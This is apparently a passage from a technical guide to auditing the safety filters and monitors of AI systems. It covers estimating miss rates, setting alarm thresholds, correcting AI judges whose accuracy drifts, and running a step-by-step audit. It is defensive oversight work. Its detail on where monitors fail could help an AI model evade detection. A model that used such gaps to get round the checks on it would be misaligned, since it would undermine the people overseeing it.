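Planted items are better suited to checking that the system works as intended. They can show that a filter has stopped running, that it receives only part of long inputs, or that an update has made it worse on a fixed set of attacks. A team can also plant harmful items in the reviewers' queue to estimate how many the reviewers overlook, though the estimate will be too low if those items are easier to recognise than the harmful items that filters really miss.

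### Setting a threshold to limit misses

A team can also use labels to choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this for a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as a safety score falls below the threshold. They run the monitor on *n* labelled unsafe examples and choose the lowest threshold for which:

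(missed examples + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target miss rate

With 199 examples and a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor may miss at most nine. A 1% target needs at least 99 examples, with none missed. This guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the team might have drawn. A stricter version holds for all but a chosen share of those sets. If that share is 5%, a 1% target needs about 300 examples with no misses.

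In principle the score could combine all of a system's filters. The threshold would then control the system miss rate directly, and nobody would need to know the correlation between the filters. Schirmer and colleagues leave combined scores to future work.

The method assumes that the labelled examples and future traffic come from the same distribution, which is hard to ensure for safety filters. If the labelled set contained only examples that the current filters caught, almost any threshold near the current one would look safe. A representative set must also include the right proportion of items that got past every filter, which only an audit of passed traffic can supply. To collect 199 harmful items by simple random sampling, reviewers would need to label about 20,000 items in the running example, or 200,000 if only 0.1% of traffic were harmful.

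Schirmer and colleagues tested their method for controlling missed detections only on mathematical reasoning, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer. The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but setting that level low caused many false alarms. In their experiments on harmful conversations, they controlled false alarms instead. On one set of red-teaming conversations, the monitors detected fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones because Llama Guard's score didn't separate unsafe conversations from safe ones well enough.

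### When an estimate expires

An audit measures particular versions of the filters on traffic from a particular period. Its estimate can become wrong later, for example when the model behind a filter changes or attackers switch to items that are harder to detect, and the filters' verdicts may not reveal the error.

The labeller's error rates can expire too. Suppose a team measures an AI judge's sensitivity and specificity once and uses them to correct its verdicts on new traffic. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* derives the bias that this produces with large samples:

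bias = [θ(s\* − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t\*)] ÷ (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

Here θ is the true share of positive items (successful runs in the paper, harmful items in this case). The judge's sensitivity and specificity are s₀ and t₀ on the data where the team measured them, and s\* and t\* on the new traffic. When harm is rare, θ is close to zero, so the second term dominates.

A small drop in the judge's specificity can distort the corrected estimate more than a large drop in its sensitivity. Suppose the team measured a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. If the specificity on the passed items in the running example is actually 99.8%, the corrected estimate will be about 1,460 misses instead of 356. If the sensitivity has instead halved to 45%, the estimate will fall to 178.

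The paper's remedy is to label a random part of the new traffic and use the judge only to reduce the noise:

estimated share = average over all items of [prediction + (label − prediction) ÷ chance of being labelled]

The first part of the estimate is the predicted probability that an item is positive, based on the judge's verdict and other features. The second part applies only to labelled items and is zero for the rest. On average, it cancels any bias in the predictions, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor. On a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, the transferred correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With a random audit, the largest bias was under 0.3 points.

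The method requires correct human labels and known, independent chances of selection. The paper does not include tests on real agents with live judges. When harm is very rare and the judge is poor, the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels, so the team needs about as many as it would for a plain random audit.

Teams that check their audit results repeatedly need wider intervals. In the paper's simulations of 200 audits, each checked after every item up to 3,000, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of audits. A *confidence sequence*, a series of wider intervals designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%. Its guarantee assumes that the true rate stays constant, so the team should start a new sequence after a change to the filters or a visible shift in traffic.

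Waiting for an alarm before collecting new labels is risky. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a procedure that monitors a safety classifier for drift and audits it with 300 fresh labels at a time. The paper notes that when no alarm fires, nobody collects labels, so nobody can confirm that the drift was harmless. Even after an alarm, the normal budget of 1,200 labels was sometimes too small. In seven of 100 test episodes, the repaired classifier first met the required standard with between 1,500 and 3,600 labels.

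Scheduled audits don't depend on alarms, but small ones detect only large changes. If the misses in the running example doubled from 356 to 712, the expected number found in a sample of 1,000 would rise only from 0.36 to 0.72. Pinterest can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence, but to do so it uses a language model to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each policy area. Better scores wouldn't remove the need for new labels. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimated the frequency of rare jailbreaks from a classifier's internal states, but had to be recalibrated with labelled data for a different style of attack.

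### An audit from start to finish

1. Write down what counts as harmful, whether the unit is a message or a conversation, and which period the estimate will cover. Record the version of every filter and don't change any of them during the audit.
2. Run all the filters in shadow mode and store each verdict and score separately. If this costs too much, do it for a random share of traffic and limit the estimate to that share.
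3. Label the items that at least one filter flagged, or a random sample of them.
4. Divide the items that every filter passed into a suspicious group and the rest, using a scorer unlike the filters. Before anyone sees a label, fix the number of labels for each group and choose the items at random within it. Give most of the labels to the rest if the aim is a low upper limit.
5. Hide the filters' verdicts from the reviewers, mix some known harmful items into their queue, and have a second person check every find.
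6. Calculate the number of misses in each group, with exact limits for groups that have few or no finds. Add the groups together and raise the upper limit to allow for harmful items that reviewers overlook. Then divide the misses by the total of misses and confirmed catches.
7. If a latent class model is also available, refit it with the new labels and see whether it agrees. A narrower interval from the model shouldn't replace the audit's interval, because it depends on the assumed form of correlation.
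8. Publish the interval with the number of labels, the dates, the filter versions and the date of the next audit. Use fresh labels after any change to the filters, including changes made in response to this audit.

A team with the two filters and the good scorer from the running example might label 2,000 items from the suspicious group and 8,000 from the rest. It would typically find about 65 misses in the first group and none in the second, and estimate the system miss rate at 3.2%. The 95% interval would run from 2.5% to 9.0%, and its upper end would rise to about 10% if reviewers may overlook one harmful item in ten.
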